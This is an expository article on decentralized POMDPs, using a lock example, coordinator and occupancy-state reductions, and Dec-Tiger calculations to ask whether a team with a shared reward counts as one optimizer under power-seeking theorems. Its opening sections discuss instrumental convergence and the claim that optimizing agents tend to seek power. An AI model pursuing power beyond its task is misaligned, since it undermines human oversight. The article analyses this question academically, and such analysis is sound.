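# Decentralized POMDPs and power-seeking theorems: when a team of agents counts as one optimizer

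## Teams with one reward and separate observations

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, models several agents that act in one environment and share one reward but receive separate observations. It suits teams whose members cannot communicate freely. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) works through examples ranging from robots clearing trash out of an office building to network nodes that must avoid transmitting at the same time. Planning for such a team is a single decision problem, which is to choose one plan for all the agents that maximizes the shared reward. But each agent must carry out its part of the plan without access to what the others have observed.

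A good deal of writing on AI risk argues that a single optimizing agent will tend to seek power almost regardless of its objective. Those results may also apply to a team with a shared reward if the team is one decision problem. That phrase can mean having one objective or having one point of view, and a team has only the first because its members have separate observations.

The informal claim behind those results is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, described on a page of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). According to the thesis, some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. Agents with very different final goals are therefore likely to pursue the same intermediate goals, and power is the most important candidate here.

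Researchers disagree about how strong a version of the instrumental convergence thesis is true. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is a convergent goal, but argues that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the thesis doesn't help predict its choice. The thesis predicts more when the agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines an informal defence of the thesis and a range of "power-seeking theorems", mainly those of Alexander Turner and colleagues. He concludes that none of them establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for existential risk. The theorems do define their subject exactly, as a decision-maker in a Markov decision process, so one can check whether a team meets the definition.

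### From one agent to several

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the basic model of one agent acting over time. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution $b_0$ over starting states, and a horizon $h$, the number of time steps (or stages). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent sees the state before it acts, so a policy only needs to map the current state and stage to an action.

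A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) hides the state. After each action the agent receives an observation $o$, with probability $O(o \mid a,s')$, and must work from that. What it can do is keep a belief $b$, a probability distribution over states, and update it by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid a,s')\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

The belief $b$ contains everything in the agent's past that is relevant to its future, so an agent in a POMDP can forget its individual observations and act on $b$ alone.

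The Dec-POMDP extends this to $n$ agents. Its components are

$$\langle D, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, h, b_0 \rangle$$

where $D$ is the set of agents, $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, and $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive. At each stage every agent picks an action, and the picks together form a joint action $a = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$. The state changes with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$. The environment then emits a joint observation $o = (o_1,\dots,o_n)$ with probability $O(o \mid a,s')$, of which agent $i$ receives only $o_i$. A single function $R(s,a)$ gives the reward for the whole team. With one agent the model is simply a POMDP.

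Some applications have no natural last stage. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) lets the process run forever and multiplies the reward at stage $t$ by $\beta^t$, where the discount factor $\beta$ satisfies $0 \le \beta < 1$, so that the total reward stays finite.

In Oliehoek and Amato's version, the agents do not observe the reward as they act. A reward can reveal something about the hidden state, and Oliehoek and Amato want all such information to appear in the observations, where the modeller can see it. The model also has no special component for messages. If one agent has an action "mark blackboard" and another can observe the mark, they can communicate through ordinary actions, states and observations. Whether a given team has a channel (any means by which one member's private information reaches another)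 therefore depends on its $T$ and $O$, and one may have to examine them to find it.

### Histories, policies and expected return

The action-observation history of agent $i$ at stage $t$, written $\theta_{i,t}$, is the sequence of what it has done and seen so far. It starts empty, and each stage adds the agent's latest action and the observation that followed:

$$\theta_{i,0} = (\,), \qquad \theta_{i,t+1} = (\theta_{i,t},\, a_{i,t},\, o_{i,t+1})$$

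The number of such histories, $(|A_i|\,|\Omega_i|)^t$, grows exponentially with $t$. In a POMDP, the agent could act on its belief, a probability distribution over states, instead of its history. In a Dec-POMDP, an individual agent cannot compute that belief in the same way, because the transition and observation functions depend on the joint action and the agent knows only its own action. A distribution over states would also not be enough, because the agent needs to predict the other agents' actions, which depend on what those agents have observed. So in general the agent has to act on its full history.

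A local policy is a rule from one agent's own histories to its actions. If the rule is deterministic, the agent can reconstruct its past actions from its past observations, so the observation history $\bar o_{i,t} = (o_{i,1},\dots,o_{i,t})$ suffices and the local policy is a function

$$\pi_i : \bar o_{i,t} \mapsto a_{i,t}$$

A joint policy is the tuple $\pi = (\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$, and this is what the team as a whole chooses. Its expected return is

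$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, b_0,\pi\right]$$

One computes it backwards from the last stage. Once the joint policy is in place, the pair of current state and joint observation history $(s_t,\bar o_t)$ behaves like the state of a Markov chain, and

$$V^\pi(s_t,\bar o_t) = R(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{s'}\sum_{o} T(s' \mid s_t,a_t)\,O(o \mid a_t,s')\,V^\pi\big(s',(\bar o_t,o)\big), \qquad a_t = \pi(\bar o_t)$$

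with the sum dropping out at stage $h-1$. Averaging over $b_0$ at stage 0 gives $V(\pi)$. The team optimum is a joint policy with the highest $V(\pi)$ among those the members can carry out. With a finite horizon and finite sets of actions and observations, at least one deterministic joint policy reaches that maximum, so the team never needs to randomize.

The clause "that the members can carry out" matters for the comparison with a single agent. A joint policy induces a map from joint observation histories to joint actions, $\pi(\bar o) = (\pi_1(\bar o_1),\dots,\pi_n(\bar o_n))$, but most maps of that type are not joint policies. A map is a joint policy only if each agent $i$ does the same thing whenever its own history is the same, whatever the others have seen. Oliehoek and Amato point out that the usual list of components omits this restriction, so the same $\langle D,S,\dots\rangle$ would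 describe a team with free and instant communication equally well. Decentralization must be stipulated separately, by restricting what each agent's actions may depend on.

### The lock

To illustrate the restriction, suppose a team of two agents faces a device with a lock. Agent 1 first decides whether the team halts or runs. If the team halts, nothing more happens. If it runs, the environment draws a one-digit code at random and shows it only to agent 1. Agent 2 must then pick one of three targets, A, B or C, and enter a digit. If the digit matches the code, the team reaches the chosen target. Otherwise, the lock jams permanently.

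| Component | In the lock |
|---|---|
| Agents | Agent 1, agent 2 |
| States | 17 in all: start, idle, ten code states (one per digit), and the final states halted, A, B, C and jammed |
| Actions of agent 1 | Halt or run at stage 0; afterwards only wait |
| Actions of agent 2 | At stage 1, one of 30 entries, each a target together with a digit; otherwise only wait |
| Transitions after "halt" | Start to idle, then idle to halted, whatever agent 2 enters |
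| Transitions after "run" | Start to each code state with probability 1/10; then to the chosen target if the digit is right, to jammed if it is wrong |
| Observations | After "run", agent 1 sees the digit and agent 2 sees a lit keypad; after "halt", both see a dark keypad; at the end both see the final state |
| Reward | 0 until the last stage, then $u(x)$ for the final state $x$ |
| Horizon and start | Three stages ($t = 0, 1, 2$); the state at $t=0$ is always start |

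The idle state serves only to make the reward arrive at the same stage on both branches. The action sets change with the stage, which is a harmless extension of the definition above. The five numbers $u(x)$ are left unspecified because claims about power-seeking concern what an optimizer would choose under many different rewards. Running leaves three targets within reach and halting settles the outcome at once, so by an argument about power, most rewards should favour running.

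Agent 2's choice matters in only one history, the one where the keypad lights up, so its local policy assigns one of 30 possible entries to that history. A controller that both saw the digit and worked the keypad could choose an entry for each code separately, which gives $30^{10}$ rules, or about $5.9 \times 10^{14}$. The team can use only the 30 constant rules, because Agent 1 knows the code but has no action that could pass it on. Each constant rule enters the same digit every time, so it is right one time in ten.

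### Three neighbouring models

If agent 2 could see the digit too, the lock would be a multi-agent MDP. Craig Boutilier introduced this model, in which several agents share a reward and each observes the state. Oliehoek and Amato describe it as an ordinary MDP with a "puppeteer" who selects joint actions. One can find the best map from states to joint actions and then give each agent its own component without losing any reward, because every agent sees the state and so knows which action to take. Mathematically, then, a team in a multi-agent MDP is a single decision-maker.

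A decentralized MDP (Dec-MDP) is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations determine the state, though each agent may see very little of it. The usual example is a group of robots that each know their own location exactly, where the state consists of all the locations. The lock is also a Dec-MDP, since the digit and the lit keypad together identify the code state. The difficulty arises entirely because this information is divided among the team's members. If the members could share observations instantly, without noise and without losing reward, any Dec-MDP would become a multi-agent MDP.

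Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, is by contrast a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP. Two agents stand before two doors, one with a treasure behind it and one with a tiger. Each can open a door or listen, and listening points to the wrong door 15% of the time. Both hear correctly with probability $0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 0.72$. If one hears the tiger on the left and the other hears it on the right, pooling the two reports leaves their beliefs unchanged. Even the imagined controller with access to all observations would therefore have to act under uncertainty. The problem is harder for agents that can't share observations, because they may open different doors, which loses the team 100 points, compared with 50 for opening the tiger's door together.

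A partially observable stochastic game has the same components as a Dec-POMDP, except that each agent has its own reward function. If agent 1 did best at target A and agent 2 at target B, there would be no single $V(\pi)$ to maximize, and hence no team optimum. Game theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by deviating alone. A game may have several of these, with no clear way to single out the best. Any argument that treats the group as one optimizer depends on a common reward, which such a game lacks.

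### Where the model comes from

Economists studied such teams before Dec-POMDPs were defined. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, wanted to study organizations with the new tools of game theory, statistical decision theory and communication theory, and started with the team, a particularly simple form of organization. Radner (2018), in an entry for the *New Palgrave* dictionary of economics, describes a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different variables and may act on different information. Team theory therefore lies between the theory of individual decisions and the theory of games. Radner's description is also very nearly the definition of a Dec-POMDP, except that a Dec-POMDP also includes the passage of time.

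Control theory brought time into the study of teams. A team is static if no member's action affects what another member observes, and dynamic otherwise. The lock is a dynamic team, though only barely, because agent 1's decision to run lights up agent 2's keypad. In *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, Yüksel and Saldi (2017) credit Radner's 1962 work with the foundational results on static teams and Hans Witsenhausen with much of the later work on dynamic teams. Witsenhausen's general model assigns each action to a separate decision-maker, so one person who acts twice counts as two decision-makers, even if that person remembers everything.

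Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) named the Dec-POMDP and established the model in artificial intelligence with *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper from 2000 whose online edition is dated 2013. They acknowledged equivalent models in control theory, and noted that Peshkin and colleagues had used essentially the same model under the name "partially observable identical payoff stochastic game". Nobody had yet studied how hard these models are to solve, and they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the finite-horizon problem, even for two agents.

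The model has since become standard in machine learning. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it to define the problem of agents learning to act as a team. Recent work often avoids using full histories. In *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), for example, each agent carries forward a limited internal state and chooses its action from that state and its latest observation.

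## Four ways to rewrite the team as a single decision-maker

A team with a shared reward makes one choice, its joint policy, which can be treated as a single decision-maker's problem in several ways. Four of these are exact reductions. Every solution of the rewritten problem translates into a joint policy with the same expected return, and every joint policy translates back, so the optimal value stays the same. The reductions differ in who the decision-maker is, what it observes during the run and what it chooses.

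| Single decision-maker | What it observes during the run | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A planner | Nothing | The whole joint policy, before the run starts |
| A coordinator | What all the members know in common | At each stage, a rule for each member that turns private information into an action |
| A planner in an occupancy-state MDP | Nothing, though it can calculate probabilities | At each stage, a rule for each member that turns its whole history into an action |
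| A player who forgets | One member's history at a time | That member's next action |

### A planner who chooses everything in advance

The simplest candidate is a planner that computes $V(\pi)$ for every joint policy before the run, gives each agent its part of the best one, and then does nothing more. The planner chooses from exactly the joint policies that the agents can carry out, so the best value it finds is the team optimum. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, call this arrangement centralized planning for decentralized control, and many Dec-POMDP algorithms assume it.

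In the lock, the planner's list has 60 joint policies, because agent 1 either halts or runs and agent 2 has 30 possible entries for a lit keypad. What agent 2 enters at a dark keypad has no effect. The 30 policies in which agent 1 halts are each worth $u(\text{halted})$. The 30 in which it runs are each worth $\tfrac{1}{10}u(x) + \tfrac{9}{10}u(\text{jammed})$, where $x$ is the target that agent 2 enters.

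Most problems have far too many joint policies to list, but the planner can work stage by stage, as in an MDP. At each stage $t$, it chooses a joint decision rule $\delta_t = (\delta_{1,t},\dots,\delta_{n,t})$, where $\delta_{i,t}$ maps agent $i$'s observation history to an action. Oliehoek and Amato (2014), in *Dec-POMDPs as Non-Observable MDPs*, describe the result as a "plan-time MDP". Its state is the list of rules chosen so far, its action is the next joint decision rule, and its transition adds that rule to the list.

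This is an MDP with a well-defined optimal value function, but that function depends on the entire list of past rules, so solving it is roughly a brute-force search through all joint policies. To save work, the planner needs a shorter summary of the past rules that still determines what is best from here on.

### A coordinator who sees only the common information

In a POMDP, the agent's belief summarizes its history. A team has no obvious equivalent because its members hold different beliefs. In *Decentralized stochastic control*, Mahajan and Mannan (2013) imagine a single stage-by-stage calculation that finds the best policies for all the members and that each member can perform during the run. This calculation could use only common information, which is what all members know and know that all the others know. If it produced actions directly, the members would ignore their private information,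 and the team would generally lose reward. The calculation therefore has to produce functions that map each member's private information to an action.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, turn this idea into an exact reduction. Split what agent $i$ knows at stage $t$ into the common information $c_t$ and its private information $\ell_{i,t}$. Now imagine a coordinator who sees $c_t$ and nothing else. At each stage it chooses one function per member, which Nayyar and colleagues call a prescription:

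$$\gamma_{i,t} : \ell_{i,t} \mapsto a_{i,t}$$

The members apply their prescriptions mechanically, so the coordinator is the only one making decisions.

In a one-stage example, two team members both see a common bit, each also sees a private bit, and each picks one of two actions. A local policy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each member has $2^4 = 16$ local policies and the team has $16^2 = 256$ joint policies. The coordinator can solve a separate problem for each value of the common bit. In each problem, a member has $2^2 = 4$ prescriptions, which gives 16 pairs, so the coordinator compares 32 pairs in total instead of 256 joint policies.

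With several stages, the coordinator faces a POMDP. Its hidden state is the combination $x_t = (s_t, \ell_{1,t},\dots,\ell_{n,t})$ of the world state and everybody's private information. Its action is the tuple of prescriptions $\gamma_t$, and its observation is whatever new data the members come to share. Once one knows $x_t$ and $\gamma_t$, the joint action follows, and the earlier past has no further bearing on the next hidden state or the next observation. The coordinator can therefore keep a belief

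$$\Pi_t(x) = \Pr(x_t = x \mid c_t, \gamma_0,\dots,\gamma_{t-1}),$$

update it by Bayes' rule, and find the best prescriptions by working backwards from the last stage:

$$V_t(\Pi) = \max_{\gamma_t}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_t,a_t) + V_{t+1}(\Pi_{t+1}) \,\big|\, \Pi_t = \Pi,\ \gamma_t\big]$$

The optimal value is unchanged because, as Nayyar and colleagues prove, any joint policy for the team can be converted into a coordinator strategy with the same expected total cost, and any coordinator strategy can be converted back into a joint policy. Fixing $c_t$ in agent $i$'s local policy leaves a function of $\ell_{i,t}$ alone, which the coordinator can issue as its prescription. In the other direction, every member knows $c_t$, so each can work out which prescription the coordinator would have issued and apply it to its own private information.

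The members thus don't need an actual coordinator. Mahajan and Mannan call it fictitious, a device for explaining a calculation that each member can perform alone. The calculation requires the members to remember all their common information. If they could forget some of it, the coordinator could not update its belief, and the reduction would fail.

In the lock, nobody has seen anything at stage 0, so the coordinator's prescription to agent 1 is just an action, halt or run. At stage 1, both members know whether the keypad is lit, and each knows that the other knows it. That is all the common information there is. The digit is private to agent 1, so when the keypad is lit the coordinator assigns probability 1/10 to each code. A prescription for agent 1 maps digits to actions, but waiting is its only action, so there is only one such map. Agent 2 has no private information, so a prescription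 for it is one of the 30 entries. The coordinator's values are

$$V_1(\text{lit}) = \max_{x \in \{A,B,C\}} \Big[\tfrac{1}{10}u(x) + \tfrac{9}{10}u(\text{jammed})\Big], \qquad V_1(\text{dark}) = u(\text{halted}),$$

and $V_0$ is the larger of the two. These are the planner's values again. The coordinator knows that agent 1 has seen the digit but can make no use of the fact, because no prescription to agent 1 changes anything.

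Prescriptions matter more in Mahajan and Mannan's own example, in which two devices share a communication channel. Each device has a one-packet buffer that only it can see. Both see what each transmitted in the previous step and, if either transmitted, whether the channel was busy. A transmission succeeds only if the channel is idle and the other device stays silent.

Mahajan and Mannan first show that a device can ignore its past buffer levels without loss, so its only private information is whether it has a packet now. Since a device with an empty buffer can't transmit, the prescription needs only one bit per device, which specifies whether to transmit if it has a packet. The coordinator's belief consists of three probabilities, one for each buffer holding a packet and one for the channel being busy. For one choice of parameters, where each transmission subtracts 0.3 from the reward and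 each success adds 1, the best strategy lets only the device more likely to have a packet transmit. The exception is right after the devices find the channel busy, when both wait for a step. Both devices can follow this strategy because they have the same three probabilities. If device 1 was allowed to transmit but stayed silent, both know that its buffer was empty.

The coordinator's problem depends on how much information the members have in common. When they have identical information, a prescription has no private information to map to actions, so each prescription is simply an action and the coordinator is an ordinary POMDP agent acting for everyone. As private information grows, the number of prescriptions grows exponentially. If only agent 2 saw the digit in the lock, the coordinator would have $30^{10}$ prescriptions to consider for that agent. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate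 Policy Iteration* (2021) gives this growth as the reason the coordinator's method doesn't transfer directly from toy games to large ones.

At the other extreme, the members have no common information beyond the model and the agreed rules. The coordinator then observes nothing, so its belief depends only on the prescriptions it has already chosen. This case leads to a reduction that works for any finite-horizon Dec-POMDP.

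### An MDP whose states are probability distributions

The summary that the planner needed is a probability distribution over world states and joint observation histories, called the occupancy state:

$$\sigma_t(s,\bar o) = \Pr(s_t = s,\ \bar o_t = \bar o \mid b_0,\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{t-1})$$

It can replace the list of past rules because it is enough to predict both the reward at this stage and the next occupancy state. If the planner chooses $\delta_t$, each agent looks up its own history, and the joint action for the joint history $\bar o$ is $\delta_t(\bar o)$. The next occupancy state is then

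$$\sigma_{t+1}\big(s',(\bar o,o)\big) = \sum_{s} T\big(s' \mid s,\delta_t(\bar o)\big)\,O\big(o \mid \delta_t(\bar o),s'\big)\,\sigma_t(s,\bar o)$$

No chance enters into this update. The world is still random, but $\sigma_t$ already lists every possibility together with its probability, and the planner never learns which one occurred. The expected reward at stage $t$ is

$$\check R(\sigma_t,\delta_t) = \sum_{s}\sum_{\bar o} \sigma_t(s,\bar o)\,R\big(s,\delta_t(\bar o)\big)$$

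For a given rule $\delta_t$, the terms $R(s,\delta_t(\bar o))$ are constants, so this is a weighted sum of the entries of $\sigma_t$. It is therefore linear in the distribution: for any two occupancy states $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ and any weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\check R\big(\lambda\sigma + (1-\lambda)\sigma',\delta\big) = \lambda\check R(\sigma,\delta) + (1-\lambda)\check R(\sigma',\delta)$$

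Together these form a deterministic MDP with continuous states, which Dibangoye and colleagues call an occupancy MDP. The planner's sequence of joint decision rules is a joint policy $\pi$. Its rewards add up to $V(\pi)$ because $\sigma_t$ is the distribution that the policy produces at stage $t$, so a sequence with the highest total reward is an optimal joint policy for the team.

In the lock example, $\sigma_0$ puts all its probability on the start state. If the rule for agent 1 is to run, $\sigma_1$ puts 1/10 on each of ten combinations, one for each code state. In each, agent 1 has seen that state's digit and agent 2 has seen a lit keypad. If the rule for agent 2 is then to enter target A with the digit 4, $\sigma_2$ puts 1/10 on the combination of target A and the history in which agent 1 saw a 4, and 1/10 on each of nine combinations in which the lock is jammed. The linear reward is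 $\tfrac{1}{10}u(A) + \tfrac{9}{10}u(\text{jammed})$, as before.

At the last stage, the optimal value is the maximum over $\delta$ of functions that are linear in $\sigma$, so it is piecewise linear and convex in $\sigma$. The update is also linear, so the same holds at every earlier stage. POMDP value functions have the same shape, which Oliehoek and Amato explain by describing the planner's problem as a POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair $(s_t,\bar o_t)$, its actions are joint decision rules, and its only observation is an uninformative "NULL". This is a non-observable MDP, and the belief in it is the occupancy state. POMDP algorithms can therefore solve Dec-POMDPs, at least small ones. Oliehoek and Amato trace the idea back to a 1973 paper by Witsenhausen.

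The planner's rules must still base each agent's actions only on that agent's own history. Without this restriction, the same formulas would describe a controller that sees every agent's observations.

Dropping simultaneous choice, however, loses no value. Peralez, Delage and colleagues prove in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* that the planner can choose the rules for a stage one agent at a time and do just as well, even though the agents will later act at the same time. Each step takes much less computation, though there are more steps.

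None of this lets the members observe more during the run. *$\epsilon$-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024), which uses the same kind of distribution for two opponents, stresses that in general neither player has access to it during play. Team members, unlike opponents, know the agreed joint policy, so each could compute $\sigma_t$ in advance. But as Oliehoek points out in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*, $\sigma_t$ can't replace a member's own history during the run, because it gives only the probability of each joint history.

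### One player who forgets

Game theorists also merge the members of a team by treating them as one player with a bad memory. They represent a game as a tree of moves, some of them random. An information set is a group of points in the tree that a player can't tell apart when it has to move, and a strategy assigns one action to each information set. A player has perfect recall if it remembers everything it has seen and done, whereas in a game of imperfect recall it may forget some of this.

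Peralez and colleagues note that one can recast any Dec-POMDP as a game tree of this sort. A single player makes all the moves, one agent at a time. When it moves for agent 1, it knows agent 1's history. It then forgets that history, learns agent 2's, and moves for agent 2. It also forgets the move it just made for agent 1, since agent 2 wouldn't know about it. Each information set therefore corresponds to one private history of one agent.

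A strategy for this player assigns an action to every private history of every agent, so it is a deterministic joint policy. The moves have the same consequences as before, so the expected return is the same, and the player's best strategy is the team optimum. In the lock example, the player decides to run, looks at the digit as agent 1, forgets it, and then faces a lit keypad as agent 2. The ten codes are now in one information set, so the player has to enter the same digit whatever the code is.

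One could treat a bridge partnership as a single player who looks at North's cards, bids, forgets the cards and then looks at South's.

Unlike the agents in ordinary control theory, this player forgets. Mahajan and Mannan define centralized control as having a single controller with perfect recall, so a problem with one forgetful controller is not centralized.

### The controller with everybody's information

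The pooled-information controller is an imagined single agent that sees every member's observations and picks every member's action. Most people probably have this controller in mind when they describe a team as one agent, but it solves a different problem from the team's. Dibangoye and colleagues call it centralized planning for centralized control, and point out that it assumes free and instant communication at every step. The controller can follow any of the team's joint policies by ignoring the extra information, so its optimal value is at least as high as the team's. The team may be unable to achieve that value.

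The difference shows up in the lock example if target A is worth 10, halting is worth 6 and everything else is worth 0. The pooled-information controller runs, reads the digit, enters it with target A, and gets 10 every time. The team gets 1 on average if it runs and 6 if it halts, so its best joint policy is to halt. The two policies therefore differ at the first move, which agent 1 makes before anyone has private information.

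Having the members copy the pooled-information controller's policy as closely as they can doesn't fix this. *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents must cross to opposite sides through one of two passages. Each passage has room for two small agents or one big one, and the agents' sizes change from episode to episode. An expert who sees both sizes sends both agents through the shorter passage when both are small. An agent copying this expert knows only its own size, so both may enter the same passage and jam it. Agents with separate views do best if each always takes its own passage. An expert who sees both sizes would have no reason to teach them this, because that policy gives up the shorter route whenever both are small.

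Copying works when policies based on the members' own observations can reproduce the expert's policy exactly, a condition Li and colleagues call identifiability. They regard this condition as a strong limitation, and their method adjusts the expert during training so that the members can follow it.

### The team optimum and member-by-member optima

All four reductions search over whole joint policies. The members might instead improve their policies one at a time, each taking the others' policies as given, until nobody can improve further. Control theorists call the result a person-by-person optimum. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which all players have the same reward.

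The following team has two agents that act once, at the same time, without observing anything. The entries are the shared reward.

| | Agent 2 continues | Agent 2 halts |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 continues** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 halts** | 0 | 6 |

The team optimum is for both agents to continue. Every team optimum is also a member-by-member optimum, because a change by one member is also a change of joint policy. But both halting is a member-by-member optimum too, because the reward falls from 6 to 0 if either agent alone switches to continuing. Both must switch together to raise the reward from 6 to 10, and a procedure that changes one policy at a time never tests that change.

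If the procedure starts with agent 1 continuing and agent 2 halting, the outcome depends on who revises first. Agent 1 would switch to halting and the team would get 6, whereas agent 2 would switch to continuing and the team would get 10. Mahajan and Mannan warn that a member-by-member optimum may be arbitrarily worse than the team optimum. The table shows how this can happen, since both agents halting would be just as stable if the 10 were a million.

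In a third member-by-member optimum, each agent flips its own coin and continues with probability 3/8. The team then averages 3.75 whichever action either agent takes, so neither has a reason to change, even though the team would get more if both halted. If both agents could see the same coin, they could split their time between the two good entries and average 8. Separate coins can't produce that distribution of outcomes. The forgetful player has the same limitation if it flips a new coin at each information set, but not if it flips one coin to choose a whole strategy before the game begins. Coin flips don't change the maximum of 10, which the team gets from the deterministic plan to continue.

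The same thing can happen in the lock. Let target A be worth 100, halting 6 and everything else 0, so that running and entering target A is worth 10 on average. Suppose agent 1 halts, and agent 2 plans to enter target B if the keypad lights up. Agent 1 has no reason to run, because running would earn nothing, and agent 2 has no reason to change its plan, because the keypad never lights up. It would help if agent 2 worked out the best action at a lit keypad, even though it doesn't expect to see one. The table above has no such unvisited situation, and only a joint change helps there.

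Roy Radner's 1962 theorem gives conditions under which every member-by-member optimum is a team optimum. The team must be static, its actions must be real numbers or vectors, and for every state of the world the reward must be jointly concave and differentiable in all the members' actions. A technical condition also keeps the relevant expectations finite. Roughly, when no member can improve the expected reward alone, its slope is zero in each member's direction. Because the function is smooth, its slope is also zero in directions where several members change at once, and a concave function is at its maximum where its slope is zero in every direction.

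Both properties are necessary for this argument. If two members choose numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 and the reward is the smaller of the two, the reward is concave but has a kink where $x = y$. Both choosing 0 is then stable, since neither can raise the minimum alone, although both choosing 1 would be better. In the table, smoothness isn't the difficulty. If the agents continue with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is

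$$10pq + 6(1-p)(1-q) = 6 - 6p - 6q + 16pq,$$

which is smooth but not concave. The point $p = q = 3/8$ is a saddle.

In dynamic teams, well-behaved rewards don't guarantee that a member-by-member optimal strategy is globally optimal. Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample has two decision-makers, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, and the first one's action affects what the second observes. Some pairs of linear rules are member-by-member optimal, yet for certain parameter values a pair of nonlinear rules does better. Nayyar and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that an affine strategy is globally optimal in linear problems with quadratic cost and Gaussian noise if the information is partially nested, meaning that anyone whose observations depend on another's action also knows what the other knew when acting. A Dec-POMDP with finite sets of actions generally meets neither these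 conditions nor Radner's.

### What "one optimizer" means for a team

A team that can be rewritten as a single decision-maker on paper therefore won't necessarily behave like one in practice. Its members also have to reach the team optimum, and if each optimizes separately, they may get stuck at a worse solution.

Even for a team that reaches its optimum, "one optimizer" means something different in each reduction. With a planner, the optimization happens once, before the run, and the members only carry out the result. With a coordinator, it can happen during the run, with every member separately doing the same calculation from the information they all share. In the occupancy-state MDP, the optimizer uses only the probabilities of what the members might see. The player who forgets sees every member's history, but only one at a time. All four reductions have one objective and one choice of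 joint policy, but none of them combines the members' private information.

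## What a team loses when its members cannot share what they see

The pooled-information controller provides a benchmark for what separate observations cost a team. Write $V^*_{\text{pool}}$ for the highest expected return this controller can achieve and $V^*_{\text{team}}$ for the value of the team optimum. The loss is

$$L = V^*_{\text{pool}} - V^*_{\text{team}}$$

It is never negative, because the controller can always ignore its extra information and follow the team's best joint policy.

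The loss depends on the reward as well as the environment. When the controller gets 10 from the lock and the team gets 6 by halting, the loss is $L = 4$. If halting were worth 10, both would get 10 and the loss would be 0.

### When separation costs nothing

Suppose the members know the starting state, and the current state and joint action determine the next state. The total reward then depends only on the sequence of joint actions. Some sequence $a_0, \dots, a_{h-1}$ has the highest total, and no policy can average more than that, even one that uses everybody's observations. The team can reach the same total if each member memorizes its own part of the sequence. So $L = 0$, even if the observations are noisy or missing, because the members can predict every state without them.

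A loss therefore requires either chance or a starting state that the members don't know in advance. The lock has a loss because the environment draws the code at random. If the code were always 4, agent 2 would enter 4, and the loss would be 0 for every reward.

Chance alone doesn't guarantee a loss, though. A team loses nothing if every member sees the state. Pynadath and Tambe (2011) point out in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that it also loses nothing if no member sees anything, since the members then have nothing to tell each other. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) describe another case with no loss, in which each member observes and controls its own part of the world and the team's reward is the sum of the members' rewards, so the team is a collection of separate MDPs.

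In general, $L$ is positive exactly when every optimal policy for the controller makes some member's action depend on something that member hasn't seen. If even one optimal policy avoids this, the team can carry it out.

### The two-agent tiger problem

In Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. The problem is small enough to calculate the loss by hand. In Nair and colleagues' 2003 version, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and neither agent sees what the other does. If both listen, each hears a sound that correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. If either opens a door, the environment places the tiger at random again, and the next sounds carry no information. The full rewards are as follows.

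| What the agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure's door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure's door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) reports team optima of 5.1908 for three stages and 4.8028 for four. One can calculate the controller's values from the rules by working backwards from the last stage.

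| Stages | Team optimum | Pooled-information controller | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | 10.8 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 22.7 | 17.9 |

With two stages, each member has heard one sound by the time it makes its last choice. If both members trusted their own sound and opened a door, they would open different doors 25.5% of the time and average about −12. Listening again costs only 2, so the team listens twice and gets −4. The controller hears both sounds. It opens a door if they agree, in which case they are right 97% of the time, and otherwise listens again:

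$$-2 + 0.7225 \cdot 20 - 0.0225 \cdot 50 - 0.255 \cdot 2 = 10.815$$

With three stages, both the team and the controller first listen twice. Each team member then opens a door only if the two sounds it heard agree, while the controller opens one unless the four sounds split evenly. Both agents therefore open the treasure's door in 52% of the team's runs and 89% of the controller's.

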